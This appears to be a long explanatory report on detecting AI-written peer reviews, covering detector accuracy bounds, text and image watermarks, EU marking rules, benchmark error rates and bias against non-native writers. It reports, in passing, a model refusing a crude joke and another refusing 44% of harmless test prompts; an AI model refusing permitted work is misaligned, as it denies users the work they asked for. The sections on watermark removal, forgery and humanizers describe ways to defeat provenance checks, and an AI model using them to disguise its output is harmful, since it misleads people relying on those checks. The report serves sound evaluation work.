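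Readers could easily take a faithful explanation as a sign that the verdict is correct. The system in *NotAI.AI* (2026) writes a short explanation of each result, and two automatic judges rated between 94.5% and 98.6% of these explanations as faithful to the detector's evidence. When the detector is wrong, a faithful explanation accurately describes the evidence that led to the wrong verdict, in the same confident prose.

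TELL, a detector presented in *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026), tries to give people reasons they can weigh. Creo and Ranganath object that most explanations come from a separate method that tries to account for a score the detector has already produced, and can easily misrepresent it. TELL instead writes comments on particular passages along with its verdict. In one example, it comments that a text describes a system with two servers and then treats one of them as the client. A reader can confirm that contradiction without any software, but it doesn't show who wrote the text, because people contradict themselves too.

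TELL's training could also have made it good at finding plausible reasons for whichever verdict it is going to give. Creo and Ranganath had another language model write example comments from pairs of human and AI-edited texts. Later they sometimes gave TELL the right answer in advance, and they rewarded comments that a further model judged credible. Five language models preferred TELL's comments to those of human experts 72% of the time, but no people judged that comparison. Creo and Ranganath acknowledge the risk that explanations anchor readers to a wrong verdict. When they examined some of TELL's failures, they often could not find any specific signs of who had written the text.

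Heat maps on images have the same weakness. If the red area covers a speaker's mouth, the viewer knows where to look but may see nothing wrong there. The viewer may then start to find the mouth odd because it is highlighted.

Explanations are more useful for discrediting a verdict than for confirming one. If the highlights fall on a heading, a quotation from the manuscript or the journal's own review template, the editors have a good reason to disregard the flag. They can also run the highlighter on a few dozen archived reviews that people certainly wrote. It ranks the sentences of any text, so it will highlight some of theirs too. Editors who have seen how suspicious those sentences look are less likely to take highlights in a flagged review as proof.

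### How good any detector could be

The distance between human and machine text limits how well any text detector can work, whatever it measures. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derive this limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, measures a detector's performance. The ROC curve plots the detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

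The total variation distance (TV) between human and model text is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in that set. For example, if only three reviews are possible, people might write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, while a model writes them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, or ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. It is 0 when the two sources have identical probabilities and 1 when they never produce the same text.

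A detector flags some set of texts, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The ROC curve therefore has to stay on or below the line TPR = FPR + TV, and the area under that line, capped at 1, gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595 | 11% |
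| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875 | 51% |

Even the best possible detector, with an AUROC of 0.875, would miss about half of the AI reviews the journal receives.

The mathematics is sound, but the claim that detection will get harder also assumes that better models will reduce the total variation (TV) between human and machine text. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with small networks trained on artificial data and with four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. For GPT-2, they could estimate TV only after replacing the vocabulary with five broad groups of tokens. In both cases, larger models came closer to the text they imitated. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that these results would generalize, because DetectGPT still worked well on the largest public models they tried. They also noted that developers now train chatbots to do more than imitate text, for example by using human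 feedback, which may make their prose less like ordinary writing.

Current detectors support that doubt, at least for text used as the model wrote it. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and flags 1% of human ones, the total variation distance (TV) between those two groups of texts must be at least 0.96. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram made no errors on 495 human passages and 297 passages from plainly prompted models, so those two groups can barely have overlapped. That result doesn't extend to AI text that people have deliberately disguised, because disguising it reduces the distance and the bound then limits detectors more tightly.

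Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the bound concerns a single sample, and that small differences add up. Suppose 55% of a model's sentences have some feature and 45% of human sentences do, so that TV for one sentence is 0.1. If sentences were independent, counting the feature and flagging texts in which at least half the sentences have it would misclassify about 31% of texts with 25 sentences. The figure falls to about 16% with 100 sentences and 2% with 400. In general, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of A is of the order of

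(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

so halving the distance requires about four times as many samples. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two texts from the same source together instead of one.

The two results are compatible. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents them as versions of the same bound with different numbers of samples. Both describe the best possible detector, which would require knowing exactly how likely people and models are to write any given text. Nobody knows this, and real detectors can perform far worse. Creo and Ranganath collected four published AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT, each on different data. The original paper reported 0.99, and later papers reported 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46.

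The reply works best for something like a social media account with thousands of posts, the example Chakraborty and colleagues use. A peer review may have only 25 sentences, and they are not independent, since one person or one model wrote them all on the same subject. Chakraborty and colleagues show that such dependence raises the number of samples needed. The editors could pool several reviews by the same person, but that assumes the person used AI for all of them or for none. If someone wrote four reviews unaided and had a model write the fifth, the pooled text would look mostly human, and the fifth review would be harder to find than if the editors had judged it alone.

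## Watermark checks and who is able to run them

The bound that Sadasivan and colleagues derived depends on how much human and machine text differ. A company that runs a model can increase the difference by adding a watermark, which makes the model choose words according to a secret pattern. One advantage of a watermark check over detectors like Pangram is that its false positive rate can, in principle, be calculated. But the check works only on text from models whose makers added a watermark, and usually only the maker can run it.

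### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a scheme simple enough to work through by hand. It changes how a model picks each token:

1. A function combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number, which seeds a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The same key and previous token always produce the same split.
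3. The model adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token as usual.

Suppose δ is 2 and the model gives a green word and a red word a 50% chance each. The watermark raises the green word's chance to 88%. If the model instead gives a red word a 99% chance, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the watermark lowers that chance only to about 93%, even if all the alternatives are green. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices where several words would fit.

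The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the split for each token and counts the green ones. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens about a share γ of the time, so a text of T tokens should have about γT of them. The detector measures how far the actual count G lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If a person wrote a 200-token review, about 100 of the tokens would be green at γ = 0.5, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A review with 130 green tokens is 30 above that average, so its z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. On a bell curve, the probability of a value at least this high is about 0.000011, or 1 in 90,000. An exact calculation gives about 1 in 75,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, for which the false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, if people had written all 2,000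 of the journal's reviews, the journal could expect about 0.06 false flags.

The same share of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a short text, because z grows only with the square root of the length:

| Text | Green tokens | z | Chance that human text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 35 |
| 100 tokens | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 tokens | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
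| 400 tokens | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |
| 200 tokens, half of them forced | 115 | 2.1 | 1 in 60 |

In the last row, the model had no real choice for 100 of the tokens, so only half of those are green, as in human text. This predictability lowers the score to that of a 50-token text with free choice throughout. Computer code is an extreme case of predictable text, since one wrong symbol can break a program.

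In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' own test, about 500 passages of 200 tokens averaged 159.5 green tokens each, and 98.4% of the passages passed the threshold. Most of the misses were predictable passages, typically ones in which the model reproduced memorised text.

Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes "Barack Obama" 30 times produces 30 green tokens from a single coincidence. The usual remedy is to count each pair of tokens only once.

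### Tournaments and hidden bits

Google has used a different text watermark, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes its method, tournament sampling. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities. SynthID-Text uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a pseudorandom score. The candidates then compete in pairs, with the higher score winning, until one is left.

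Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose the model draws "grey", "overcast", "windy" and "wet", and the key scores each word 0 or 1. In the first round, "overcast" (1) beats "grey" (0) and "windy" (1) beats "wet" (0). The key then gives the two winners new scores for the final, where "overcast" (1) beats "windy" (0), so the model writes "overcast".

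The detector recomputes these scores for the words in a text and averages them. Words chosen without the key average 0.5. When two different words compete in the tournament, the winner scores 1 three quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. When both candidates are the same word, the average stays at 0.5. For example, every candidate is likely to be "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

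Tournament sampling can preserve the quality of the text. Averaged over all possible scores, it picks each word exactly as often as the model would without a watermark, whereas the green list makes some words more likely. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. The watermark changed prose no more than a different random seed would have. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points, and the detector did little better than chance.

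OpenAI developed its own text watermark, textGrain. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), it combines the randomness of green lists with a method that preserves the model's word probabilities, and it limits how much of the model's freedom to choose words the watermark can use. This makes the output less repetitive but the watermark harder to detect.

Image watermarks usually hide a string of bits. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises three methods. Stable Signature alters a generator's decoder so that every image carries the same bits, and a second network reads them. VideoSeal uses one trained network to insert the bits and another to recover them. Tree-Ring instead places a pattern in the random noise from which the generator starts. Its detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate that noise and compares it with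 the pattern.

The test for hidden bits resembles the green-token count. If a signature has 32 bits and an image without a watermark has a 50% chance of matching each one, about one in 100,000 such images will match 28 or more.

### One key for every text

These probabilities hold for a key picked at random, but a provider picks one key and uses it on everything. In an example from Dao and colleagues, 90% of keys never flag human-written text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider with one of the bad keys wrongly flags 10% of human-written text.

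A key could easily be a bad one for peer reviews, because reviewers share many stock phrases. If one provider's key happens to mark most of the word pairs in "the authors should clarify" and similar phrases as green, every review that uses those phrases will score too high. Counting each pair once per review doesn't help when the same pairs recur across all 2,000 reviews. Images can have the same problem. If a network reads nearly the same bits from every screenshot of a web page, and the provider's signature resembles those bits, it will flag most screenshots.

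Dao and colleagues measured false positive rates under 1,000 keys, with thresholds that should have given 1%. For textGrain, the average stayed near 1%, but some keys had rates well above it. SynthID's main detector has no formula for its error rate, so its threshold has to be set using a sample of unwatermarked text. This keeps individual keys near the target as long as new texts resemble the sample. Python code did not resemble it, and every key exceeded the target. The highest false positive rates in the study were above 40%. The study tested public or reconstructed versions of the software, and the companies' own keys and thresholds may produce higher or lower rates.

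Where the error rate has a formula, a stricter threshold is enough to guard against a bad key. To keep the overall risk within 1%, a provider can allow 0.5% for the risk of a bad key and 0.5% for false positives under a good one. It then flags a text only if the calculated probability is below 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. If the average false positive rate across keys is that low, at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%. The review with 130 green tokens would still count as a match. This correction doesn't work for detectors that set their threshold from sample texts, as SynthID's does, and Dao and colleagues advise against using them where a false positive would do serious harm.

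### What a match means for the journal

A match is evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words. According to Anthropic, a match cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. If a reviewer writes in Portuguese and has Claude translate the review, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. A review that a person wrote could also contain Claude's watermark if it includes long quotations from a manuscript that Claude wrote.

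A journal that allows polishing may still prefer watermark checks. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can affect only the corrections, which are often too few for the watermark to be detected. A watermark check should therefore flag polished reviews less often than the detectors that Saha and colleagues tried, at least when the polishing is light.

A missing watermark shows much less than a detected one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons Claude's text may lack a detectable watermark, including heavy editing, translation and short length. The text may also come from another company's model, whose watermark needs a different key, or from an open model on the reviewer's own computer, where the reviewer controls how the model picks words and can leave the watermark out.

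Suppose AI wrote 200 of the 2,000 reviews, and 100 of those came from models whose watermarks the journal can have checked. If the check catches 80 of those 100 and flags no human-written reviews, 120 AI-written reviews remain among the 1,920 without a match. A review without a match still has about a 6% chance of being AI-written, down from 10%, so an editor should not clear a reviewer because the check found no watermark.

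### Removal and forgery

Watermarks in long texts can survive a good deal of editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a version of their scheme in which the model never uses red tokens. Someone who changes 200 of 1,000 tokens can create at most 400 red ones, since each change also affects the list for the next token. That leaves 600 green tokens and a z-score of 6.3. Gentler watermarks in short texts are more fragile. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the textGrain detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a false positive target of 1%, but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed.

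Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that no watermark can resist every attacker. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. Strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed version answers the original request as well as the marked one did.
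- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and a long series of them can lead to almost any other good answer.

Because the false positive rate is low, only a small share of all good answers carry the watermark. An attacker who keeps moving from one good answer to another will therefore almost certainly reach one that is unmarked. That answer can differ in meaning from the original, since a student, for example, only needs an essay that would earn the same grade.

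Zhang and colleagues also ran such an attack on three text watermarks. Average z-scores fell from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6, and GPT-4, which judged quality, only slightly preferred the originals. The proof is convincing given its assumptions, but these are easier to accept for an essay on a general topic than for a review of one manuscript, where a small change can introduce a technical error that a weak judge would miss. The theorem also does not rule out what Zhang and colleagues call weak watermarks, which survive copying and limited editing. A weak watermark will mostly catch reviewers who paste in a model's text without trying to hide it, and there may be many such reviewers.

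Forgery is more worrying for someone accused, because it puts a mark on content that the model did not create. A person with the key to a green-list watermark could forge it by hand, choosing green words more often. Attackers without the key have tried to infer the pattern from large numbers of marked texts. Forgery can also take no skill, since anyone can ask a marked model to rewrite a genuine text. The risk seems small for the journal, whose reviewers submit their own reviews, but it is larger for a leaked document or photograph that passed through several people, some of whom may have wanted to discredit it.

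### Who can run a check

The key that finds a watermark can usually also forge it, so providers keep their keys secret and run the checks themselves. (Public-key watermarks, which let outsiders check for a mark without being able to add one, would avoid this.) At the beginning of December 2026, the arrangements at two large providers were as follows:

| Content | What carries a watermark | Who can have it checked |
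|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: text | Output of 19 Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
| OpenAI: images and audio | Supported output of ChatGPT and the API, among others | Anyone |
| OpenAI: text | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU; API output anywhere if the customer opts in | Researchers first |

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. It promised a watermark in every model launched from 2 August 2026, and has since added one to many earlier models, going back to Claude Opus 3. Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes certain settings for how the model picks words. The detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it. A journal owned by a university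 might qualify as educational, while a commercial publisher would probably have to apply as media.

OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public web page where people can upload an image, and later audio, to check for the watermark. For images, the tool also checks for a signed record of origin attached to the file. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive. OpenAI cautions that a match does not show who created the content, or that it is accurate or unedited. The tool covers only OpenAI's own content.

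OpenAI has been more hesitant to watermark text. In 2024 it explained why it had built a text watermark but not released it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, its reasons included that even a low false positive rate would affect many people at such a scale, and that the burden would fall on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write. OpenAI began watermarking text in October 2026 to comply with EU law, but its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that the automatic marking applies only in the EU. A journal will therefore normally find no watermark if a reviewer in Boston or Seoul uses ChatGPT.

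An editor who gets a match has to trust the provider about almost everything behind it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can inspect how strong the watermark is, how the provider set the detector's threshold, or how it manages the keys. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot identify a user. That may well be true, but a provider that secretly gave each customer a separate key could trace a text by seeing which key matched, and outsiders could not detect this with any test.

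Outsiders struggle even to confirm that a watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has a watermark. In the test, the model repeatedly writes a number and then chooses one of four fruits. A watermark should make the choice vary consistently with the number. None of the ten initial versions of the test found the watermark. An experiment on an open model showed one possible reason. If the software treats words in the prompt as already used, it switches the watermark off where the test measures it.

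A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable, and none in two Claude models that had no announced watermark at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. When Anthropic later added watermarks to the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size. That is fairly good evidence that the test had found the watermark, though an open model without a watermark also produced a shift that large.

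With access to the detector, the journal could learn more than this, even without the key. It could submit several thousand reviews from its 2017 archive, where every match would be a false positive, and some new reviews it had Claude write. The results would hold only until the provider changed its key or threshold, and the journal might not hear of the change.

### What EU law asks of detectors

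These companies are marking text largely because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to ensure that their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The transition period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission.

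The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in June. Signing is voluntary, but signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It listed only 95 for the section on marking and detection. The other section covers labelling deepfakes and published text.

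Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, although, according to the Code, these watermarks may be less reliable than those in very long text. They must also provide a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge and, where the public may see the content, open to the public. However, providers may restrict access to detectors for watermarks in free-form text, because these detectors may give misleading or low-confidence results. A provider that does so must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including media, independent researchers, and educational and research organisations. It must lift the restriction when more reliable methods become standard.

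The Code makes detectors that work without a mark, which it calls forensic detectors, optional and says they were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's requirements. That judgement applies to the technique in general, and the Code cites no test of Pangram or any other product. Providers that offer a forensic detector may also restrict it to experts. Where it can, a provider must say whether a result comes from a watermark, attached metadata or forensic detection, so an editor should know what kind of evidence is behind a flag.

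Two other provisions would help the journal directly. Providers must delete submitted content immediately after the check, which matters because peer reviews are confidential. On request, they must also supply the result as a signed file that identifies the text and the time of the check. An accused reviewer could use the file to confirm that the provider returned that verdict for that text, but not that the verdict was right.

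The Code is weaker on error rates. Signatories must measure them on varied content, including content their own system did not make, but the Code sets no maximum rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may use internal ones, and they need not involve independent experts. Regulators can demand the documentation, but the Code gives editors no similar right.

For now, an editor who wants to check the 240 flagged reviews for watermarks has to apply to each provider separately. Signatories to the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, for example through a shared detection service or a public signal in the content that shows which provider's detector to use.

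## Measuring error rates on items of known origin

For some watermarks, a provider can calculate the false positive rate from a formula. No such formula exists for a trained detector like Pangram, so the journal has to count the detector's errors on a reference set. The labels in that set have to come from a record of each item's origin, because nobody can label the items by looking at them.

### Building a reference set

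Testers usually rely on a text's date to show that a person wrote it. A review that the journal received before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 is almost certainly human-written, although cautious testers choose an earlier year because weaker language models already existed. A web page from 2019 may contain newer text, so Epoch AI took its blog posts and fiction from copies that the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had saved before 2022. The journal's submission system probably holds time-stamped copies of old reviews.

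AI text is easy to label because the testers generate it themselves, but how they prompt for it affects the result. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) used four detection methods to score Russian texts that four models wrote for 45 tasks. The instructions ranged from a neutral specification to a request to avoid the typical features of machine writing. Changing the instructions shifted the scores from all four methods, three in one direction and one in the other, even though each comparison used texts from the same model. The journal should therefore generate reviews in several ways, including a bare request and a request to imitate a reviewer's earlier work, and count the misses separately for each.

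Testers can take photographs with a camera they control and keep the original files. Many phones merge or sharpen pictures with neural networks, so testers have to decide in advance whether such pictures count as authentic.

As with training data, the human and AI items should ideally differ only in origin. In Kirichenko's collection they also came from different sources, and a classifier given only the source's name typically separated them perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1. Formatting can mislead in the same way. When Kirichenko removed emphasis markers but left the words unchanged, a confident "machine" verdict changed to "human".

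*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found that even the type of space used in a text changed one detector's error rate. The detector, which the researchers had built themselves, wrongly flagged 28% of essays by Czech schoolchildren. Those essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces on the page and appeared in none of the study's other texts. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the false positive rate rose to 58%. Epoch AI tried to keep such incidental features from affecting detectors' verdicts by removing titles and headings from every passage. It also had to shorten GPT-5.5's passages, which left them ending mid-thought, so it cut the last sentences of the other passages too.

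The supply of older text known to be human-written is fixed, and it becomes less useful every year as writing habits change and more of it may end up in detectors' training data. Newer text would solve this, but its origin is uncertain. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a commercial detector, on 100 thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 and 100 from 2023 to 2025. It flagged 4% of the older abstracts, which must be errors, and 11% of the newer ones. The extra flags may reflect real AI use, a change in how students write, or chance, since the samples are small. The journal could get some new text of known origin by asking volunteers to write reviews in a room without internet access, but few reviewers would agree, and people may write differently under supervision.

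### Four detectors on six genres

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and a free one, a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2 output. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart on the same topic and of similar length, which made 7,968 AI passages.

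With the threshold at 0.5 for every detector, the results were as follows:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, from the easiest model to the hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few AI passages only because it flagged nearly everything. Originality.ai did well on text from Gemini but missed more than a third of the passages by Claude Opus 4, so a test with Gemini alone would have been misleading. Jabarian and Imas also put every AI passage through StealthGPT, a humanizer. Pangram then missed at most 5% of the passages for any combination of genre and model, Originality.ai up to 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%.

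Some of the paper's other figures come from thresholds that the researchers chose separately for each genre, using the same passages on which they then measured the errors. For Pangram, these thresholds ran from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. A customer with new texts doesn't know the answers and can't tune a detector this way, so the figures for a fixed threshold are a better guide. (The researchers also compared the detectors under fixed caps on the false positive rate.)

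The passages were probably easier to classify than peer reviews would be, and none of the six genres is scientific writing. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000. Some of these had no full stops, which is partly why a standard readability formula put the human excerpts at an average school grade of 45, compared with 8 to 10 for the AI versions. A program could separate many of these excerpts from the AI versions without using any information about AI. At least one of the short AI passages is a refusal. The human original was a crude joke from a blog, and Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it would prefer not to write jokes of that kind.

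GPTZero objected that the researchers had relied on a field that averages the AI probabilities of individual sentences, which the company says should not be used to classify whole documents. GPTZero repeated the test using its document-level verdict and reported one false positive, where the original figures imply about 14. It also reported 52 misses among the 7,968 AI passages, compared with 85 for Pangram.

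The objection to the field seems fair, but GPTZero's rerun used a model from December 2025, released after the study came out, so the new figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the field and how much from the newer model. The company says it did not explicitly train on these passages. The journal can avoid this kind of dispute by testing a detector through the same screen its editors use and recording the verdict they would see.

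### Imitations of 99 authors

Epoch AI's test is smaller, but it uses newer models and includes a simple attempt at evasion. Its 495 human passages, each about 500 words long, came from 99 well-known writers, split equally among bloggers, fiction authors and scientists. Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by an author and asked each model to write a new piece in the same style on a subject of its choice. Epoch AI then gave the same model a plain request for the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", so each imitation has a plain counterpart.

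| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25 of 99 (25%) | 24 of 99 (24%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. Pangram and GPTZero both had the most trouble with Gemini's scientific imitations. Pangram missed 16 of 33, but with so few passages, its true miss rate on them could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Some of the misses were verdicts of "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Counting those as detections lowers Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

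These results matter more to the journal than the Chicago ones, because a peer review is more like a scientific paper than a novel or a résumé. A reviewer who gives a model five old reviews to imitate, which takes a few minutes and no technical skill, might escape detection about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI did not test humanizers or editing by hand, either of which might raise the miss rate further.

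### What zero errors proves

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. Suppose it flags a share p of all human texts. The chance that it flags none of n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. Statisticians call the 3/n limit the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it. They gave 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when n is over 30.

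For Pangram and GPTZero in Epoch AI's test, the limit is 3/495, or about 0.6%. If people had written all 2,000 of the journal's reviews, a detector with that false positive rate would wrongly flag about 12 of them.

But the 495 passages are not independent, because each author supplied five. A detector that reacts to a person's writing habits will tend to flag all five or none. In the extreme case, five passages by one author provide no more information than one, so n is 99 and the limit is 3/99, or about 3%. That would mean 60 false flags among the 2,000 reviews. The appropriate limit is between 0.6% and 3%, depending on how similarly the detector treats different texts by the same person.

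Pangram's score of 0 out of 1,992 in the Chicago study gives a limit of 0.15% for a mixture in which half the texts are excerpts from old novels. For the 100 restaurant reviews alone, the limit is 3%.

The journal can use the rule to decide how many archived reviews it needs. If the detector flags none of 300 reviews by 300 different people, its false positive rate is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% would take 3,000 such reviews, again with none flagged. The rule applies only when there are no false flags. With one, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n. These limits don't account for flaws in the reference set, such as the non-breaking spaces, or for differences between new reviews and the archived ones.

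### Writers whom detectors flag more often

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for some people. Suppose 2,000 people each write one review without AI, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the reviews by 200 people who write in a certain way and none of the others. Its overall false positive rate is 0.5%, but all ten people falsely accused are among those 200.

The best-known evidence of such a bias concerns people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors flagged 5% of the eighth-graders' essays and 61% of the TOEFL essays. Of the TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and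 89 by at least one.

Liang and colleagues suspected that a limited vocabulary made the essays too predictable. When they had ChatGPT replace words with ones a native speaker might use, the average false positive rate fell to 12%, so having AI rewrite an essay could make it look more human. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. These experiments are good evidence that the detectors of 2023 responded to vocabulary, but the samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2 as their underlying model.

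Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on the same essays more than two years later. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is far below the 2023 average but still too high for a journal with many international reviewers. Predictability no longer seemed to be the cause, since it had almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores. In Czech, they found no consistent bias in any of the three detectors they tried. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by foreign learners and 1% of those by native schoolchildren. The learners' essays were less predictable than the children's, probably because they contained more grammatical mistakes. A finding about English learners therefore can't be assumed to hold for learners of another language.

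Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used writing closer to the journal's. Their sample was about 104,750 documents written by non-native writers from 2018 to 2022, many of them academic manuscripts, from the archive of a professional editing company. Thirteen publicly available detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100% on the same documents. The 100% rate is mostly a result of how the researchers converted every detector's scores to a common scale and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Binoculars had the lowest rate, but Adam and colleagues found that it also misses nearly all recent AI reviews. The study included no native writers, so it cannot show whether detectors wrongly flag one group more often than the other. It also tested no commercial detectors.

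Its more useful comparison is between each document and the version corrected by a native-speaking editor. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. A reviewer who pays for help with English may therefore be more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector the journal uses.

There is less evidence about other groups. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference is small, and some posts are from as late as 2024, so a few may be AI-written. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for testing detectors for bias, includes texts labelled by the writer's race, age, dialect or status as an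 English learner.

The journal should measure the false positive rate separately for reviewers who write in a second language. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 of their archived reviews, with none falsely flagged, to show that the rate for this group is below 1%. If it doesn't know which reviewers these are, it can use the country of each reviewer's institution as a rough guide.

### Keeping the test up to date

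Even a carefully measured error rate may not hold under distribution shift, when the items a detector judges differ from those it was built or tested on. Al Ali and colleagues trained one of their detectors on Czech newspapers, magazines and books. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of new human texts of the same kind, but 66% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. Error rates can also rise when the generator changes. The detector Plagramme missed 4% of texts by GPT-4o but 35% of texts that Llama 3.1 wrote from the same kind of prompt. Image detectors also tend to do worse on images from generators newer than their training data.

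Detectors sometimes change. Epoch AI warns that companies can update their products without notice, and GPTZero says its website and API always use the latest model.

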